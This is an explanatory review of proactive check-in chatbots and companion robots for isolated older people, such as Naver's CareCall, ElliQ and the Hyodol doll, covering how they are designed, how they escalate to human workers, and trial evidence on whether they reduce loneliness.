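# Proactive check-in chatbots for isolated older people: loneliness, dependence and engagement-driven design

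## What are check-in chatbots, and what are they meant to change?

A check-in chatbot is a conversational system that contacts people on its own initiative to ask how they are and keep them company. Governments, care services and companies now offer these systems to older people, especially those who live alone. One example is Talking Buddy, an automated telephone service from the South Korean company Naver Cloud. In late 2024 it called Chung Yun-hee, a woman in her seventies on the outskirts of Seoul, while she was vomiting. She managed a few words and hung up. The service alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia. Her account appears in The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times.

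Naver designed the calls, which last two to five minutes, to ease loneliness, detect emergencies and stimulate cognitive function. In Chung's case, a call detected an emergency. Her rescue depended on escalation, in which the system passes a worrying answer or a missed call to a human worker, and it would have happened even if the calls had done nothing for her loneliness. Chung also said that the calls make her feel "that I am not forgotten", but one person's remark cannot show whether such calls reduce loneliness.

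A companion chatbot is any conversational system that people use mainly for company or emotional support, whether or not it makes the first contact. Check-in chatbots differ from other companion chatbots because they make proactive contact, which is a call, message or spoken prompt that the system starts without a request from the user. Much of the research concerns people who open an app when they feel like talking, and its findings may not apply to someone who gets a call from a chatbot every morning.

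### Four forms, and who pays for them

Phone calls are the easiest form of check-in for the user, who needs no new device. Naver's service began during the pandemic by asking people a single question, whether they had a fever. Local welfare officials, who had too few staff to call everyone, then asked for a version that could hold a conversation. It launched as CLOVA CareCall in a district of Busan in November 2021, and about three years later 128 of South Korea's 229 cities, counties and districts had adopted it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. The service runs on subscription, and social workers encourage older residents to enrol. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes smaller European services: Madrid City Council's PALOMA, which calls people over 75 who live alone, and Finland's Aapo,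 which works through an ordinary telephone. There is also a private market. In August 2026 the Korean company Cheongyeon launched a daily call aimed at people in their fifties and sixties with elderly parents, as 백 (2026) reported in *AI가 부모님 말벗 된다...청연케어 안부콜 출시*. The buyer is therefore likely to be the son or daughter of the person being called.

The best-known table-top robot is Intuition Robotics' ElliQ, a lamp-like device with a screen. New York's Office for the Aging agreed to place it with more than 800 older residents in the company's first partnership with a state government, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York program will provide companion robot ElliQ*. Eligible New Yorkers get it free through local agencies, while private buyers pay start-up and monthly fees (Hoodline, 2026). Washington State had introduced statewide reimbursement by July 2026, according to an Intuition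 Robotics press release (2026).

Talking dolls are mostly a Korean development. Hyodol, a soft doll shaped like a small child, greets its owner at the door and gives reminders about meals and medication. Its maker says around 14,500 are in use in South Korea, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail, *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026). Owners buy some of the dolls, governments rent out others, and nursing homes also have some.

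Apps have the weakest tie to any care service. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. Of these, 168 had used conversational AI in the previous three months for company, to share everyday experiences, to express feelings or to seek reassurance. The questionnaire listed Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi, which are general-purpose assistants. The user or a relative installs such an app and pays the developer for any subscription, so nobody has to commission it on the user's behalf. The user also usually starts the conversation. Doubao used in this way is a companion chatbot, and it is a check-in chatbot only if it starts conversations unprompted.

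### Loneliness and social isolation

The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) distinguishes loneliness, the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the connections a person wants and those they have, from social isolation, an objective lack of sufficient connections. Public programmes often speak of "lonely and isolated" older people as if the two were one condition.

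A widow who eats with her son's family every evening and sees friends twice a week may still be very lonely if she has lost the one person she confided in. A lifelong bachelor who speaks to a shopkeeper on Tuesdays and to hardly anyone else is isolated, but he may be quite content. If he isn't lonely, a daily automated call can't relieve his loneliness, though it might detect that he has fallen. The widow already has people who would notice a fall, so the call has to offer her something that her family and friends do not. Living alone is a third condition, and by itself it is weak evidence of a person's friendships or feelings.

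According to WHO's *Reducing social isolation and loneliness among older people*, around 11.8% of older people are lonely, compared with about 16% of people of all ages, and rates are highest among adolescents and younger people. Estimates depend heavily on the population and probably on how loneliness is measured. ICT&health, for example, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 70 studies that found a rate of around 23% among older Europeans. By WHO's figures, isolation is more common than loneliness in old age, affecting from one in four to "up to 1 in 3" older people, though WHO says the data on isolation are more limited.

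Loneliness and social isolation are both associated with earlier death. Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, pooled 86 studies that followed older adults over time. Compared with others, the death rate was 14% higher among lonely people (hazard ratio 1.14), 21% higher among people living alone (1.21) and 35% higher among socially isolated people (1.35).

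These associations may partly reflect illness, which can keep people at home, wear down their friendships and raise their risk of death. Researchers can adjust only for the illnesses they have measured. The ratio for loneliness was 1.08 in studies that accounted for cognitive function and 1.16 in those that did not. Nakou and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and they calculated that a new study of loneliness could plausibly find a ratio between 0.89 and 1.46, a range that includes 1, meaning no link.

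Another reason for caution is that the link between loneliness and death is weaker over longer follow-up. The ratio for loneliness was 1.22 in studies with less than five years of follow-up and 1.10 in longer ones. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States*, a September 2026 comparison of matched adults of all ages with and without a recorded diagnosis of loneliness, shows a similar decline, from 1.52 after one year to 1.29 after five. One would expect this pattern if some people become lonely because they are already seriously ill, although other explanations are possible. These studies were also observational and did not test whether becoming less lonely improves survival, so they do not show that a chatbot that lowers someone's loneliness score also lowers their risk of death.

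### How researchers measure the outcomes

The most used loneliness questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items, each scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. The shortest of its common short forms has three items, covering lack of companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated from others. People answer "hardly ever" (1), "some of the time" (2) or "often" (3), so totals run from 3 to 9. Higher scores mean more loneliness on every version. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, reviewed 17 studies of conversational systems for older people without cognitive impairment. Twelve of the studies measured loneliness, ten of them with some version of the UCLA scale. Point changes can't be compared directly across versions, because a two-point fall is a third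 of the range on the three-item form but only a thirtieth on the 20-item one.

Researchers often measure isolation with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. It asks how many relatives, and how many friends, respondents are in contact with, could talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Each answer scores 0 to 5, for a total of 0 to 30, and a score below 12 indicates a limited network. Chen and colleagues excluded AI systems from the count to separate respondents' human networks from their digital ones. In their sample, 23.4% scored below 12 and 15.7% lived alone.

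Emotional dependence has no such settled instrument. It means relying on a system to manage one's feelings, with distress when the system is unavailable or difficulty limiting its use. Chen and colleagues wrote four statements of their own for the purpose. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that:

- they rely on talking with AI to calm down when upset;
- they feel unsettled when their usual AI application is unavailable;
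- they find it hard to stop or limit the conversations;
- they find it hard to manage their emotions without them.

The score is the average of the four ratings. The ratings had good internal consistency, but nobody has validated them against an outside criterion, and there is no cut-off above which a person counts as dependent. The score is useful because it doesn't depend on how often someone uses a chatbot. Two people may talk to one every day, one as a pleasant habit and the other because the evening is unbearable otherwise, and a count of conversations would treat them as the same. The statements suit apps better than phone calls. Someone whose check-in call ends after five minutes has little chance to find it hard to stop, so a low score on that item would mean less for a user of Talking Buddy than for a user of Doubao.

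### From points to a standardised effect

Because studies use different scales, reviewers convert their results into standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose a trial assigns older people by chance to daily automated calls or to no calls, and after three months the group with calls averages 0.5 points lower on the three-item UCLA scale. In the Guangzhou survey the standard deviation on that scale was 1.67. Taking that as the spread:

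0.5 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 0.30

The standardised effect is 0.30, which is between small (0.2) and medium (0.5) by a common rule of thumb. A 3-point difference on the 20-item scale would give the same figure if the standard deviation were, say, 10 points. The average would fall by half a point if half the people moved one answer one step, from "often" to "some of the time", and the rest did not change.

Before-and-after studies, which have no comparison group, need a slightly different sum. Satake and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes themselves. If scores are equally spread out at both measurements, that quantity is

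SD of changes = SD × √(2 × (1 − r))

where r is the correlation between people's first and second scores. None of the studies in the review reported r, so Satake and colleagues assumed 0.5. The square root is then 1, and a half-point fall again comes out at 0.30. With r at 0.7 the identical fall would come out at 0.39, and with r at 0.3 at 0.25. They reran the analysis with both of those values as a check.

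The missing comparison group is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. People tend to join a programme when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better three months later without it. An effect of 0.30 in a before-and-after study includes any such improvement, whereas the same effect in a randomised trial is measured against similar people who got no calls.

### Less lonely, more engaged, more connected

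Loneliness scores measure how lonely people feel. Engagement is how much they use a system, counted in calls answered, messages, minutes or days. The Lubben scale is meant to measure human contact. There is no particular reason to expect the three to change together.

Engagement can rise without any change in loneliness. An older man may answer every call because he knows a social worker will visit if he misses one. A high answer rate is good for a service that watches for emergencies, but it doesn't show whether he enjoys the conversations.

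Loneliness can also fall while people have less human contact. Oh Sun-hwa, a Korean nurse who recommended a Hyodol doll to one of her patients, told AFP that she had seen the dolls significantly ease depression among older people living alone. She also worried that families might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents. When time with a machine replaces contact with people, this is called displacement. If Oh is right on both counts, a loneliness questionnaire would show an improvement but would not measure the lost visits.

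Some developers try directly to increase older people's contact with others. Meela, an AI companion in a senior living facility in the Bronx, encourages residents to join activities and talk to other people, according to *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, a guide from the National Council on Aging, a US charity. If that works, residents might talk to Meela less, and a company that judged its product by minutes of use would count that as a failure. Researchers have so far paid much more attention to users' feelings than to their contact with other people. None of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed measured social isolation with a validated scale.

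## How do the systems start and steer a conversation?

Automated care calls follow a timetable. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025) gives the full timetable for a randomised trial registered by researchers at Seoul National University, which it lists as ongoing. The participants are 65 or over and already receive a state-funded care service. Their calls run on SK Telecom's conversational platform, NUGU, not Naver's CareCall.

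For twelve weeks, the system phones each person in the intervention group twice a week, trying up to three more times if nobody answers. On each call, it asks one to three questions drawn at random from eight topics: meals, sleep, health, exercise, medication, social contact, everyday activities and mood. A woman asked about sleep might say that her neighbour's dog kept her awake, then go on to talk about dogs. The system can discuss other subjects, but its prompts (written instructions) direct it back to health and wellbeing, so it might soon ask whether she rested during the day.

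Drawing questions at random keeps the calls short and varied, but a topic can go unasked for weeks. If one, two and three questions are equally likely, a call contains two on average, and each topic has a 2 in 8 chance of coming up. The chance that mood doesn't come up in four consecutive calls, or two weeks' worth, is then 0.75⁴, or about 32%. During that time, someone whose mood was sinking would have to mention it unprompted.

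### What a language model adds to a script

In a scripted system, developers write the questions and the possible paths through them in advance, and an answer that fits none of the paths gets a stock reply. A language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so developers don't have to anticipate every answer. In an example from Naver, a person names kimchi as a favourite food and CareCall asks whether they make it themselves.

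The same freedom makes a model harder to control. Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, interviewed ten of CareCall's developers. The developers had struggled to add specific health questions that municipal officials asked for, partly because they could not be sure what the model would do. Naver now combines free conversation with set tasks. For example, according to Naver Cloud, the system gives safety advice during a severe weather alert and asks about damage after the weather has passed.

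Naver's engineers also had to keep the model in its role as an AI chatbot. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that opens the conversation, talks about everyday topics for 10 to 15 turns and then ends the call. It must not suggest going for a walk together or offer to ring the person's daughter, because it can't do either. It also must not bring up the weather first, because it has no information about the date or conditions outside.

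To teach a model these rules, Bae and colleagues started with 250 dialogues written by people and had a large language model generate 25,000 more. Annotators marked the first line in each dialogue where the chatbot broke a rule. The lines before it became examples to imitate, and the marked line became an example to avoid. The team discarded everything after the marked line because the error might have affected the rest of the conversation. Only 30.4% of the generated lines remained.

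During training, each word carries a penalty that depends on p, the probability the model gives it:

- for a word in a good line, the penalty is −log p, which shrinks as the word becomes more likely;
- for a word in a bad line, the penalty is −log(1 − p), which grows as the word becomes more likely.

With natural logarithms, the penalty for a word in a bad line is 2.30 if the model gives the word a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Training therefore makes a line like "I'll call your daughter" improbable, but it can't rule it out. In August 2026, ICT&health still listed misunderstandings, interruptions and promises the system cannot keep among the limits of Korean care calls.

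When a person signs up for CareCall, local officials explain that the caller is an AI. After that, CareCall repeats this only when the conversation requires it, according to Futurium's *AI for people*, a case study of the service on a European Commission website.

### What happens after a worrying answer or a missed call

After a CareCall conversation ends, a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) processes what the person said. In the version that Jo and colleagues studied, it rated meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise as positive, negative or unknown. It also raised an emergency alert for signs such as chest pain, dizziness, high fever or difficulty breathing. According to the current manual, Naver Cloud's *Campaign status*, requests for help trigger emergency alerts too. Staff can see the results and play the recording on a web dashboard.

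Who looks at the dashboard depends on the municipality. In some places, a welfare officer does this and can arrange services directly. For a pilot in 2022, Seoul hired 14 part-time social workers through a social enterprise that employs retired people over 55. Jo and colleagues interviewed five of these workers, who were each responsible for 20 to 28 people. The people in their care were middle-aged rather than old. The workers checked the recordings for signs such as skipped meals or poor sleep, phoned anyone they were worried about, and reported to the city's social services if the problem needed more than a phone call. Lee reports in *'I Have an AI Friend, So I'm Not Lonely!'* that in the city of Pohang, where the system calls every Monday, health centre staff contacted a resident who had told it that they were struggling.

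A missed call can also lead to a visit. CareCall retries up to three times within a set period and then reports the call to the institution as "not received", according to Kang, Lee and colleagues' (2025) study of people with dementia, *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*. After missed calls in Gyeonggi Province in 2023, staff of the provincial social service institute phoned the person themselves, and local welfare officers went to the home to check for an emergency. Of 5,900 calls in about two months, 463 were missed, and workers followed up each one on the same day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi-do, 5,900 Consultations in 2 Months for AI Elderly Companion Service*. The checks identified 15 people with signs of crisis, mainly health problems, a need for care or a lack of money. Most of the missed calls were probably false alarms,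 but each still took up a worker's time.

Other authorities have used different rules for people who do not answer. The Asia Business Daily reported that Seoul's Gangnam district checks the home immediately when a household does not answer. When Naver officially launched CareCall in 2022, the dashboard flagged people who had not answered for two consecutive weeks, according to Kang's *Naver Officially Launches 'Clova Care Call'*.

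These rules determine how long someone could lie on the floor before anybody noticed. Suppose a man answers his weekly call on Monday morning and falls that afternoon. He waits a week for help if staff visit on the day he misses the next call, and 14 days if they act only after two missed weeks. Dongdaemun, another district of Seoul, schedules calls twice a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dongdaemun-gu to Launch AI-Based "Anbu Confirmation All Care Service" in June*, so the wait for the next call alone could be about two weeks. Chung Yun-hee's hernia happened to coincide with a call, but somebody at risk of falling also needs an alarm that works between calls.

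### How ElliQ decides when to speak

ElliQ sits in the room with a camera and a microphone, and a proprietary algorithm, rather than a fixed schedule, determines when it starts a conversation and what it suggests. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, some of whom work for Intuition Robotics, list the algorithm's inputs in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (2024). These inputs are a learned profile of the owner's personality, interests and habits; the owner's reactions to earlier suggestions; the time of day; whether the owner seems available; and sentiment analysis, an automated estimate of how someone feels. If a woman usually accepts music after breakfast, for instance, the robot might offer her a song when she sits down at nine, and wait if she is busy.

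ElliQ prompts its owner several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some people. The company had set the frequency after beta tests in 2018 and 2019 with about 200 people aged 62 to 97 in California and Florida. It collected usage data, interviewed users and, with their consent, filmed some of them at home with an extra camera. It then adjusted how and how often ElliQ took the initiative, and which activities it offered. The company did not publish these results academically, so outsiders can't check whether it chose the frequency people liked best or the one that led to the most use, which may well differ.

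Broadbent and colleagues describe a relationship that develops as the robot adapts to its owner, and in which "trust" builds up. They write that this trust can be classified by the frequency, variety, consistency and conversational depth of a person's interaction with ElliQ. All four measure engagement, so a woman who relies on the robot completely for her pill reminders but otherwise ignores it would appear to trust it less than a man who talks to it at length every day because nobody else is in the house. If replies to prompts count as interactions, the company could also raise the "trust" score by having ElliQ speak more often.

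People also monitor ElliQ's users less closely than CareCall's. Intuition Robotics sells ElliQ as a consumer device and does not intend it to detect medical conditions. With feedback from a family practice, the developers designed a weekly report that users can share with their doctor, because doctors had no time to read daily data on dozens of patients. The report might show a gradual decline in activity, but it would come too late for an emergency like Chung's. Broadbent and colleagues describe no equivalent of CareCall's missed-call procedure.

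### What the system remembers

A language model works only with the text it receives, so without a memory it starts each call with no information from earlier ones. The people Jo and colleagues interviewed in 2022 found CareCall impersonal partly for that reason. Naver added long-term memory later that year.

The memory consists of a few sentences. After each call, a language model summarises anything noteworthy about five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places the person visits. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, give the example of a note about regular clinic visits for leg pain. Such notes go out of date, so the system has to compare each new sentence with each old one. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022), by researchers at Naver and the Korean university KAIST, sets out four possible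 outcomes:

- **Keep the old sentence** if it already contains the new information.
- **Replace the old sentence** if the new one contradicts or extends it. "Just got positive results from COVID test" replaces "Haven't got COVID tested yet".
- **Keep both** if they are unrelated.
- **Delete both** if the matter is over. When someone with a cold reports that it is better, the system drops the cold and the recovery, because a leftover note could confuse later conversations.

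Choosing between these takes some common sense. "Planning to see a doctor" and "went to the hospital" do not contradict each other, yet the second should replace the first. The best model matched the annotators' agreed label for 84% of test pairs, close to the rate of about 88% for individual annotators. A wrong choice could still lead the chatbot to ask about a leg that healed weeks ago.

During the next call, the system ranks the stored sentences by their relevance to the conversation and passes the top few to the language model, along with the conversation so far. If the person mentions going for a walk, the system may retrieve the note about leg pain, and the model may generate the question "How is your leg feeling?" The note is only a cue, so the model may not use it. Jo and colleagues sampled 93 people who had CareCall with memory and had answered at least two of the calls in the first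 four weeks. Over ten weeks, 27 of them received no questions based on memory.

When the system does ask about something from an earlier call, such as whether the person's leg is better, the call can feel personal, as users told Jo and colleagues. This takes very little stored information. In the dataset that Naver built to develop the method, the memory averaged 3.4 sentences per session. The memory excludes names, addresses and medical diagnoses, according to Kang and colleagues, and Naver deletes the data if the person withdraws consent. But it includes symptoms and clinic visits, which many people would consider just as private.

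Accurate memories can still come up at the wrong moment. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, whom they did not select for age. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been feeling low two days earlier. Guo and colleagues propose that a companion check five things before it uses a memory:

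- whether the information is still valid;
- whether the user's boundaries permit its use;
- whether it adds anything to the reply;
- whether something in the present conversation justifies it;
- how much of it to use.

Depending on the answers to its checks, the companion ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks permission first. Naver's update rules cover only whether a memory is still valid. Two language models compared 400 pairs of replies and picked those written with the checks more often, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. No human users took part, so this is weak evidence that people would prefer those replies too.

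### A doll in the role of grandchild

Naver modelled CareCall's manner on a social worker making casual conversation, and trained it not to act as if it were the user's child. Hyodol's designers instead made their doll play a loving grandchild, according to *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025). Sensors in the doll's head, hands, ears and body respond to touch and movement. Every day it asks about mood, pain, meals, medication and sleep. It also offers songs, exercises, quizzes and religious material, and its owner can chat with it freely. An app passes the monitoring data to the owner's guardians and to local welfare centres.

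Hyodol's approach draws on behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that encourages people to return to healthy routines. The designers expect closeness to the doll's persona to help, since a widow who would silence a pill alarm may take the pill if a "grandchild" reminds her. Some owners treat the doll like a real grandchild, making clothes for it or tucking it in at night.

Bae and colleagues barred CareCall from saying "Grandma! I'm here!", among other lines. This would be untrue of a caller with no body. A doll is physically present, but it isn't a grandchild. Many owners presumably know this and enjoy the pretence, but a person with dementia might forget it. The grandchild role also makes the doll harder to put away. Someone who tucks a doll in at night may feel uneasy about leaving it in a cupboard, whereas few people would feel guilty about hanging up on an automated call.

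### Stopping, and the systems compared

CareCall ends a conversation after at most 15 exchanges, and Kang and colleagues put the average call at about a minute and a half. Staff also set the time and frequency of calls in advance, as Naver Cloud's *CLOVA CareCall glossary* explains, so talking more today does not bring an extra call tomorrow. However, the 15-exchange limit means the system may hang up just as someone begins to talk about her late husband. ElliQ and Hyodol have no such limit in their published descriptions. Their owners can ignore them or switch them off, but an owner who has come to depend on the companionship may be the least able to do so.

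| System | What starts contact | Frequency | Memory | Human backup | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul trial calls | Timetable | Twice a week, with up to three retries | None described | Usual home visits and phone checks continue | Calls end after 12 weeks; no limit on call length described |
| CareCall | Timetable set by local staff | From twice a week to twice a month | A few sentences on five topics, updated after each call | Staff see alerts and missed calls, then phone or visit | At most 15 exchanges per call |
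| ElliQ | Algorithm using camera, microphone and learned profile | Several prompts a day | Profile of personality, interests and habits | Technical support; weekly report that users can share with a doctor | None described |
| Hyodol | Daily check-ins; sensors that respond to touch and movement | Daily, plus free chat at any time | Log of answers and use; no memory of conversations described | Guardians and welfare centres receive monitoring data | None described |

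## Do they reduce loneliness in controlled trials?

Two research teams pooled the evidence on older people in 2026, and their findings seem to conflict. Satake and colleagues found that loneliness fell after people used a conversational system. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found no statistically significant effect on loneliness.

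Satake and colleagues also report a fall in loneliness as a positive number, while Gou and colleagues report it as a negative one, because a group that ends up less lonely than its comparison group has the lower score. Gou's −0.67 is therefore an improvement nearly twice as large as Satake's 0.350. It is also far less certain, as the 95% confidence intervals in brackets show. These intervals give the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data.

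| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same people before and after | Two groups at the end of randomised trials |
| Sign of an improvement | Positive | Negative |
| Loneliness | 0.350 (0.180 to 0.520); 10 studies | −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23); 3 trials, 190 people |
| Depression | 0.464 (0.327 to 0.602); 9 studies | −0.25 (−0.48 to −0.02); 7 trials, 533 people |

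### The before-and-after studies

All ten loneliness results that Satake and colleagues pooled showed improvement, with effect sizes from 0.02 to 0.96. Robots did somewhat better (0.479) than smart speakers, chatbots and on-screen characters (0.274), but the robot figure comes from only four studies, and its interval of 0.023 to 0.935 includes 0.274. Most of the 17 studies in the review were small, with a median of 18 people using the system, and they lasted from three brief sessions to four months.

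Only one of the 17 studies used a system built on a large language model, and it did not report the averages needed to include it in the pooled effect. The 0.350 therefore describes older systems. Today's systems hold much freer conversations, which could make them better company, but these studies can't show whether they are.

None of the 17 studies had blinded outcome assessment, in which whoever judges the outcome does not know who used the system. Blinding is hard to arrange when the outcome is loneliness, because participants rate it themselves. A woman who has had a talking robot on loan for a month and has grown fond of the student who set it up may well report slightly less loneliness at the end. That would bias every study in the same direction, so it isn't very reassuring that the results of all ten agree.

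Scores can also improve through arithmetic alone. Imagine 300 older people whose usual scores on the 20-item UCLA scale are 40, 45 or 50, with 100 people at each level. Everybody has good and bad weeks. On any given day, half the people at each level score 5 points above their usual score and half score 5 points below it. A new service screens all 300 and enrols those who score 50 or more:

- People who usually score 40 reach 45 at most, so none of them qualify.
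- Of those who usually score 45, the 50 who are having a bad week score 50 and qualify.
- Of those who usually score 50, the 50 who are having a bad week score 55 and qualify.

The 100 recruits have an average loneliness score of 52.5 on the day they join. Three months later, half are having a good week and half a bad one, so their average is back to its usual 47.5. This 5-point drop would happen even if the service never called them.

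This is regression to the mean, and a control group lets researchers separate it from the effect of the calls. If the service randomly assigned 50 of the recruits to get calls and 50 to get none, average loneliness scores in both groups would fall by about 5 points even if the calls did nothing. If the calls lowered loneliness by a further 2 points, the first group's average would fall by about 7, and the difference of about 2 points between the groups would be the effect of the calls.

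Nobody knows how much of the 0.350 comes from regression to the mean. The effect would be small in a study that accepted people regardless of how lonely they were and larger in one that recruited people because they were lonely. Satake and colleagues warn about this and note that the few controlled trials in their review found only small differences between groups.

### Why the randomised estimate is so uncertain

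Gou and colleagues avoided the problem by including only randomised trials, but they found just three that measured loneliness. On the 20-item scale, which spans 60 points, a standard deviation of 10 points would make their interval run from a 26-point improvement to a 12-point deterioration. That is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or considerable harm. Good evidence that these systems do nothing would be a narrow interval around zero, such as −0.1 to 0.1 standard deviations.

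Part of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the trials. Gou and colleagues put I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, at 89%. The rest comes from having so few trials. A confidence interval is calculated as

estimate ± multiplier × standard error

With many trials, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Gou and colleagues used the more cautious Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which raises this multiplier to 4.30 for three trials. Their interval extends 1.90 on either side, so the standard error is 1.90 ÷ 4.30, or about 0.44. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval would have been −1.54 to 0.20, which is much narrower but still includes zero.

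Gou and colleagues suggest two reasons why the systems might fail to relieve loneliness. Older people often become lonely through bereavement or retirement, which a chatbot can't reverse, and they may find a machine's replies shallow. Both reasons are plausible, but the three trials have not established that the systems do fail.

### Three trials of three different things

The largest of the three trials tested PARO, a robotic baby seal that doesn't talk. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a systematic review of such devices, describes it as moving its head and flippers and making cooing and whistling noises. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) report the trial in *Effect of a Group-Based Personal Assistive RObot (PARO) Robot Intervention*. They recruited people with mild dementia from four day care centres; Gou and colleagues counted 118 participants. The intervention was a 30-minute group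 session once a week for six weeks.

Loneliness improved much more in the group that had sessions with PARO, a robot seal, than in the control group. The F statistic, which compares a difference between groups with the variation expected by chance, was 54.7 for loneliness and 3.36 for depression, and both results were statistically significant. The improvements lasted for at least a month after the sessions ended. Some of the benefit may have come from meeting weekly as a group, which gives people something to do and laugh about together. In describing the trial's dataset, Chen (2023) limits the findings to older adults with mild dementia.

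The second trial had no comparison group without a voice assistant. Marcia Shade's team at the University of Nebraska recruited 50 people over 60 who lived alone and had chronic pain, and randomly assigned them to a standard or an enhanced version of a voice assistant. Both groups were to use it twice a day for 12 weeks. According to USC Ostrow's *AI Useful in Helping Older Adults who Experience Pain and Depression* (2025), a summary of the results, both groups reported less loneliness, depression and interference from pain by the end.

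For each group, that is a before-and-after result with the weaknesses already described. The random assignment can show only whether the enhanced version worked better than the standard one. If both versions had reduced loneliness by the same large amount, Gou's method would have given an effect of zero.

Participants also started the sessions themselves. *Interactive Voice Assistant Routines* (Shade, Yan and colleagues, 2023), an early report on 37 of them, found that the enhanced group started an average of 50 morning routines and the standard group 16. If there was one morning routine a day, that is about 60% of mornings against 19%. Pain fell by a similar amount in both groups despite the difference in use. A companion paper, *Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*, notes that the trial may have missed people with more intense loneliness and pain.

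Only the third trial compared a talking machine with no machine. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, in care homes in England and Japan. Residents had six sessions with it over two weeks, of up to three hours each. They could chat, play games, watch videos or call relatives, and software produced the robot's side of the conversation without a human operator.

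Twelve residents had a version of Pepper adapted to their culture, so that it might ask an English resident about football. Another 11 had a version with less cultural knowledge, and 10 had their usual care and no robot. On an eight-item UCLA scale scored from 8 to 32, average loneliness changed as follows:

- from 14.9 to 14.3 with the culturally adapted robot;
- from 18.8 to 17.2 with the more limited robot;
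- from 15.7 to 16.5 without a robot.

The differences favoured the robots but were not statistically significant. With groups this small, a real benefit could easily go undetected. Gou and colleagues appear to have used only the first and last groups, since the average ages they list match those two. They also compared scores at the end of each trial, in this case 14.3 against 16.5, but 0.8 points of that 2.2-point gap existed before the participants met the robots.

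The pooled estimate of −0.67 comes from three trials with 190 participants, only 22 of whom took part in a comparison between a conversational system and no such system. The trials tested a robot seal, an upgrade to a voice assistant and two weeks with the robot Pepper. None involved automated phone calls, and it is hard to see how a council could use an average of such different interventions to choose a check-in service.

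A broader review has more trials and a narrower interval, though its subject is further from check-in chatbots. Meier, Buchtova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, pooled seven randomised trials with 580 people of all ages. They included any intervention delivered mainly through technology, which could include self-help programmes and video calls as well as robots. The average effect was −0.21 (−0.59 to 0.17), again an improvement that could be due to chance. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −1.14, a large improvement, and 0.63, a moderate deterioration.

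South Korean researchers have since studied care robots among older people living alone, in *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026). The subtitle calls it an "explanatory sequential mixed-methods study", meaning the researchers collected measurements first, then used interviews or similar material to explain them. Such studies may or may not assign participants at random, so the label doesn't establish that this was a randomised trial.

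### Tokyo: a robot with people behind it

The clearest positive result comes from a trial in and around Tokyo, which Murayama and Takase (2025) describe in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. They recruited people aged 65 or over who lived alone, had no certified need for long-term care and scored at least 6 on a three-item loneliness scale (their version runs from 3 to 12). A computer assigned 36 people to have a small robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks and 37 to have nothing. Five people dropped out, leaving 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and 94% were women.

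The robot spoke first every morning and evening, with automatic messages that included quizzes and small tasks. It also gave reminders about medicines, meals and appointments. When a participant talked to the robot, it sent the recording to a trained operator, and that person, not a language model, wrote the reply that the robot read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could also send messages through the robot. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to 18.

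On the 20-item UCLA scale, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points (0.4 to 5.9) is equivalent to people moving three of their twenty answers one step towards "never". Dividing it by the spread of scores at the start, about 11 points, gives a standardised effect of roughly 0.28.

Without its control group, this trial would have looked much like the studies that Satake and colleagues pooled. If first and second scores correlate at 0.5, as they assumed, the robot group's 3.7-point fall is an effect size of about 0.36, close to their average of 0.350. The control group's 0.6-point fall accounts for about a sixth of the robot group's fall. Regression to the mean probably had little effect here, because the loneliness test excluded only 3 of the 76 people screened. The fall among controls would probably be bigger in a programme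 that enrolled only the loneliest applicants.

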